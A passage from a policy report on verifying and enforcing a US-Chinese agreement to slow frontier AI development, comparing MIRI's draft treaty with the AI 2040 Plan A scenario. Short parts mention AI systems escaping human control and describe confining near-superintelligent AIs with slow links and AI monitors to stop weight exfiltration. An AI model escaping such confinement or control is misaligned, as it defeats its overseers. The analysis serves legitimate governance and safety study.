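| How visible are the inputs? | Mines and large plants are visible, but a plant's purpose may not be | Silos are easy to see, mobile launchers harder | Hardly visible | Factories are visible, and the gases stay in the air | Data centres are visible, but algorithms and the purpose of a run are not |
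| How fast does it change? | Over years | Over years | Slowly, then faster with genetic engineering | Slowly | Over months |
| Do civilian and military uses overlap? | Mainly in making fuel | Little | Almost completely | Military use was minor | Almost completely |
| Who owns it? | Governments | Governments | Governments and private laboratories | Companies | Mostly companies |
| Could a small lead be decisive? | Possibly, for a short time | Unlikely once both sides could retaliate | Unlikely | No | Disputed |

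Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and found what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into it when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and it is so widely used that inspections would expose many other secrets. Of the five technologies they place there, including drones and cyber weapons, only biotechnology led to an agreement, the badly flawed Biological Weapons Convention. They expect AI to join this group and suggest that countries limit how others use it instead of what they build. The Shenzhen understanding on military operations is a limit of this kind.

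But Coe and Vaynman's prediction is about military AI. A slowdown that covered all frontier training would not require inspectors to tell military models from civilian ones. They note that countries in the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A general slowdown would also make checking easier at an economic cost. Inspections could still reveal sensitive information, because the data centres might also serve armies and hold companies' secrets.

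Analysts disagree most about whether a small lead in AI could be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that a superintelligence could remove an enemy's ability to retaliate, either by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to make any advantage temporary. If they are right, a country would gain less by cheating, and an agreement could work with less intrusive inspections.

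### Where does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. They also note that governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and sell it around the world. After Hiroshima, it was clear that atomic bombs were dangerous, but many people still doubt that AI could escape human control.

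The comparison with nuclear weapons can also make AI agreements seem harder to reach than they are. An AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it, while a nuclear bomb mainly threatens its owner's enemies. Each government therefore has a selfish reason for caution that was much weaker in the nuclear arms race.

Controlling a scarce input may not work for as long as planners expect. The Baruch Plan relied on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer practical, as Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. An agreement based on controlling advanced chips would run a similar risk if more countries learned to make them.

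People who use the comparison have a good reply to these objections. Zaidi and Dafoe study the failure of 1946 because a country with a monopoly on a powerful technology seriously considered giving it up, which is rare, and because the records show how its leaders made their decisions. They don't treat it as a forecast, since it is a single case. In GCSP's article, the diplomat Thomas Greminger says that states with very different world views have cooperated against shared threats, and that a common sense of danger may be enough to start. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites SALT, in which bitter rivals found limits they could check from a distance. On this view, negotiators can borrow methods such as the INF sensor without assuming that AI is like a bomb.

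Nuclear arms control is a less encouraging example of speed, since the superpowers took 26 years to get from the Baruch Plan to SALT I and 41 to reach the INF Treaty's inspections. By 1959 they already had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Political change can speed up negotiations. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes Vaynman's argument that new leaders or unrest can make an agreement possible, and the successful INF talks began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. But if AI matches top human experts within a few years, governments will have to invent and agree on inspections much faster than they did for missiles.

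## Could a US-Chinese agreement to slow down be checked and enforced?

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, what they were used for, and whether researchers were finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Inspectors can find and count chips and data centres. Training runs would be harder to recognise, because they use the same chips that companies use to answer customers' questions. Research is even harder to monitor, because a better algorithm can fit on a memory stick.

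Most proposals therefore start with chips. Frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and only a few companies can make them. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by what they require of a country. A government can use some of them, such as satellite photography, without the other side's help, but others work only if a country admits inspectors or accepts special hardware.

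### What could inspectors detect?

Each country would first declare its data centres and chips, and the other would check the declaration against sales records, factory output and satellite photographs. Any large data centre missing from the list would be a violation, whatever its owner used it for. Officials could start on this immediately, but they might miss smuggled chips and perhaps consumer ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to track chips, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a cheater could use consumer chips instead.

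The chips themselves could also provide evidence. Some can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Future chips might also prove their location. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner could refuse to update a chip's software. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips were.

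Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that these inspections could begin at once if governments let inspectors in. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at short notice. Counting chips would not show what they were being used for, though measurements of power and heat might give some clues.

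Inspectors could monitor a data centre's traffic with *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps would compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passed. An auditor could later demand the original data for a particular moment and check that it matched the fingerprint, so the operator could not invent an innocent record afterwards.

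The auditor would then have to confirm that the chips had done what the operator said. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests repeating some of the declared work on separate computers. Each country would supply machines that it trusted, and the two sides would compare the results. If 1% of the recorded work were illicit and inspectors repeated 300 randomly chosen pieces, they would miss all the illicit work only about 5% of the time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that some cheating is too small to matter, and that a country that wants to stay undetected has to worry about much smaller risks than an open attacker does.

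Taps are not ready for use yet. In a research note on their feasibility, Cankaya says engineers still have to establish whether the optical signals will be strong enough to split and whether factories can make enough of the devices. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, argues that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such technology as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Even if taps worked perfectly, they could not monitor data centres that inspectors hadn't found.

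A simpler option is to restrict data centres to *inference*, which means running existing models. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody was training models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities with fixed software, limited connections and components that let data flow in only one direction. RAND says builders could make them with proven technology, although it designed them to protect models from theft, not to enforce a treaty. Existing data centres would need conversion kits, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says engineers still have to build (interview in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

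Restricting chips to inference would not stop all progress. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks and learn from the successes. Generating these attempts is a form of inference, so a country could do it on monitored chips and then use the attempts to train a model on a smaller hidden cluster. Strict limits on outgoing data would make this harder but would also restrict services that send customers a lot of data, such as video generation. If an agreement came before the technology was ready, the AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

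Informants could expose violations that technical monitoring misses. Article X of MIRI's draft treaty would protect employees, officials, suppliers and others who reported hidden chips, banned research or false declarations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could pass laws to protect informants now, but informants may still come forward late. The senior scientist who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme defected 17 years after the treaty banning it. Before reporting a violation, a Chinese engineer would also have to believe that a foreign promise of protection covered their family.

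### Two designs for an agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their November 2025 draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow development and use increasingly capable AI to make later systems safe.

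| | MIRI's draft agreement | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ calculations; needs approval and monitoring above 10²² | Stops at first, then resumes in audited data centres under a shared limit on capability |
| Chips | Groups larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, must be in monitored sites | Nearly all known chips move to audited sites, and countries keep building more |
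| Research | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Allowed, but frontier companies must publish their algorithms |
| End | When the danger is no longer catastrophic | Restart in about 2040, after a pause that begins in about 2035 |
| Last resort against cheating | Disrupting the cheater's project | Destroying data centres that each country has built within its rival's reach |

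MIRI's upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's AI safety law. Some existing models exceed it, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale. The draft also makes exceptions for specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

The chip limit follows from these thresholds. An H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² calculations but about four years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect most small businesses and university groups.

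Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would come into force in stages, starting with measures to build trust. The US and China would lead its executive council. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers, but reply that racing could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Plan A also begins by stopping training. Each country declares its chips, moves them to audited sites and limits them to running existing models while negotiations continue. Training then resumes under *total research transparency*. Companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models, but keep the weights private so that a secret project can't copy them. If one country objects to a line of research, the two countries discuss whether to ban it.

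In the scenario, the US and China raise the limit on capability together until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They then pause and have the AIs work on alignment. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario, explains that safety at this stage depends mainly on confining the AIs. They work in secured data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, while other AIs and people monitor them.

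The two designs differ mainly because MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI slightly below superintelligence would help. MIRI thinks early systems might be neither trustworthy nor able to solve alignment quickly. The AI Futures Project worries more that the agreement won't last, since treaties collapse and hidden projects make progress. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group accepts that a longer halt would be better if the deal were stable and more capable AI didn't help much with safety. Someone who is more confident that the treaty will last than that AI will help with safety should therefore prefer MIRI's design.

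If the Plan A deal fails, companies could use the enormous data centres that countries built during the slowdown for a very fast race. A contributor commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* announcement would prefer to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15–30 years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for describing in great detail how to monitor what everyone is doing, but not how the two countries would decide what to forbid. Governments that disagree about the danger could look at the same published algorithm and still argue for months about whether to ban it.

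### How much monitoring would an agreement need?

Monitoring that is good enough to prevent cheating can cost more than governments will pay. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models this problem as a game between a leading country and a follower. The two countries agree on a level of monitoring, pay for it, and then each decides whether to pause or attempt a breakout. If monitors discover the breakout in time, the other country can resume development.

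In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2 points and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would race. A cheater caught in time gets only 1 point, as if both had raced. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

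"In time" means before the follower has caught up with the paused leader. Suppose this takes w months, and monitors would discover a continuing breakout at an average rate of m times a month. Their chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). An agreement can then hold only if

0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 1.5 / η,

where η is the cost of each unit of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and 0.383 is the value of mw that gives a 32% chance of discovery. The right side is the most monitoring either country would buy, since each gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 points from a joint pause. Gan sets η at 27. The two sides are then equal when w is about 6.9 months, and with less time than that the agreement can't hold.

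The time available shrinks during the pause because countries keep adding chips. If the country that is behind cheats later in the pause, it has more compute and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 points | 1.5 points |
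| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 points | 1.5 points |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 points | 1.5 points |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 points | 1.5 points |

The cost exceeds the gain at month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, where the calculation stops because the planned three-year pause would end before a new breakout could succeed. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay in restarting after a discovery moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Plan A's main pause would last five years.

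These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrank as compute grew, the agreement might last only until month 12.4. The model leaves out false alarms, and its monitoring costs exclude the risk of revealing secrets. Like Gan's results for an American slowdown, the dates depend on the follower doing little research of its own. In the case closest to the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's compute, the limit is month 8. With equal compute and a six-month lead, no agreement can hold at the assumed monitoring cost.

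With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that tried to break out would still succeed about two times in three. Governments would probably want to catch most attempts. With the same figures, a 90% chance of discovery at the start of the pause would take away about 5.2 points, more than three times what either country gains. That loss would have to fall by about 70% before governments would accept the monitoring, which is a good reason to develop network taps before anyone negotiates a pause.

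### What would happen to a country that cheated?

The most direct response to a violation is to resume development. This needs no court or army, and neither country has to carry out the threat if both comply, but the threat has to be believable. Gan's example gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 80%, as in the paper's simulations of a race, the leading country would rather keep waiting than join one. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating, and the countries most afraid of AI could be the easiest to exploit. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

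Trade measures are less dangerous but slower. MIRI's draft lists sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and the machines that make them. These could seriously harm a small country that depends on imports. Using them against China or the United States would hurt both sides, and a country that expected to win control of superintelligence within a year might accept the losses. If an agreement released chips to China in stages, withholding the next batch would be a quicker penalty.

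Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a much harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The arrangement doesn't require a treaty, but they recommend making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities, and telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate.

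*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that such threats would work. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But if one of them saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself, it might take that risk, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat could therefore fail to stop a breakout early on, and by the time a government was willing to carry it out, doing so could be too dangerous. A government that feared an attack, even mistakenly, could also strike first in a crisis.

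Supporters can reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so clear rules are better than surprises. This is a fair point, but a rule about when to attack depends on good information. A hidden data centre is hard to attack, and a government whose training run failed by accident could mistake the failure for sabotage.

Under Plan A, the two countries would agree on the threat beforehand to make it less warlike. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. This would remove much of the compute available for a renewed race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*,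 objects that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and that making data centres easy to attack need not make anyone safer. In a crisis, each country might rush to seize the other's sites before its own came under attack.

### Could a country hide enough chips to matter?

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors at chip factories would track new ones. The scenario assumes that a secret project might have the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in 2029, compared with about 200 million worldwide. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

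Half a million H100s would use very roughly 700 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized power station produces, although newer chips would need less. A government could spread the chips over many sites, but it would then have to keep more people quiet. However, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, 100 times MIRI's limit, in about five days. Plan A can tolerate a secret project of this size because the monitored companies would be far ahead of it. Under a halt like MIRI's, nobody would be moving ahead, so hidden chips would be more dangerous. This is one reason MIRI wants an agreement before countries build many more chips.

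Counting chips would help even if inspectors never found the missing ones. Gan assumes that a cheating country uses its whole national programme, which would be difficult with inspectors in its declared data centres. In the simpler version of the model, restricting a cheater's own research to 1.5% of its chips would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to about 26, even if it could copy the leader as easily as before. The other country would have that extra time to discover the breakout and respond.

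Nobody has tested the 98.5% figure. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also depends on when the count takes place, since chips that leave the factory before an agreement are harder to trace than those made under inspection.

### What if better algorithms make chips less important?

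Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, five years from now a run of about 4 × 10²¹ calculations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could finish that run in six days. A single discovery can also save years of work. The transformer cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, according to another estimate in the paper.

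MIRI concludes that an agreement must restrict research as well as chips, though it says restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of banned work. But researchers could develop an algorithm using small experiments and keep it secret until they had a chance to use it.

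Plan A relies on publication to slow research into better algorithms, since rivals would share the benefit of any discovery. One critic objected that most progress in AI has come from researchers freely sharing ideas, and that publishing a very efficient algorithm could put superintelligence within anyone's reach. Another commenter answered that sharing it only between the US and Chinese governments would still let either one run it in secret. Both objections seem right, so if a very efficient algorithm exists, neither way of sharing it would be a good solution once someone finds it. A supporter of Plan A argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on chips would also slow the search for better algorithms.

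### Would inspections give away too many secrets?

AI data centres contain model weights, private conversations and sometimes military work. A country may refuse inspections that would make the country easier to attack, as Coe and Vaynman found with earlier weapons. Designers of network taps try to limit what inspectors learn by using fingerprints, which do not reveal the data behind them. A sealed facility could repeat the selected work and report only whether it matched. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a checking cluster with strict limits on the information that can leave it. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because inspectors could wipe the AIs' memories afterwards.

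These methods could protect secrets well if they worked, but the devices would also be a tempting target for spies. Each country's engineers would have to trust that the other side had not hidden a transmitter in a tap. The proposed solution is to let each side inspect the equipment and use its own machines for the calculations, but the two countries would need time to negotiate these arrangements for every new generation of hardware.

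Plan A would require more transparency, because American companies would have to publish algorithms they now guard closely. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States would lose less by this if China could steal the algorithms anyway. The companies would probably resist either way, since their investors have paid for the secrets. MIRI's ban on research would reveal less about algorithms, but it would require more intrusive questions about individual scientists' work.

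### What about countries outside the agreement?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably reach today's frontier within a couple of years. They therefore propose offering nearly every country security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining the agreement, and sanctioning those that refuse. The AI Futures Project expects other countries to join in return for a share of the benefits, and thinks few could do much alone.

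Friedman thinks this understates the difficulty, because the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines would bargain over exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. But having so few suppliers makes enforcement easier in most of the world. A country that wanted to build a frontier model outside the agreement would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the few companies that make them operate in places where the United States or China has a lot of influence. Enforcement would be harder against a country that already had a large stock of chips when the agreement began, so negotiators would need to include countries with big data centres from the start.
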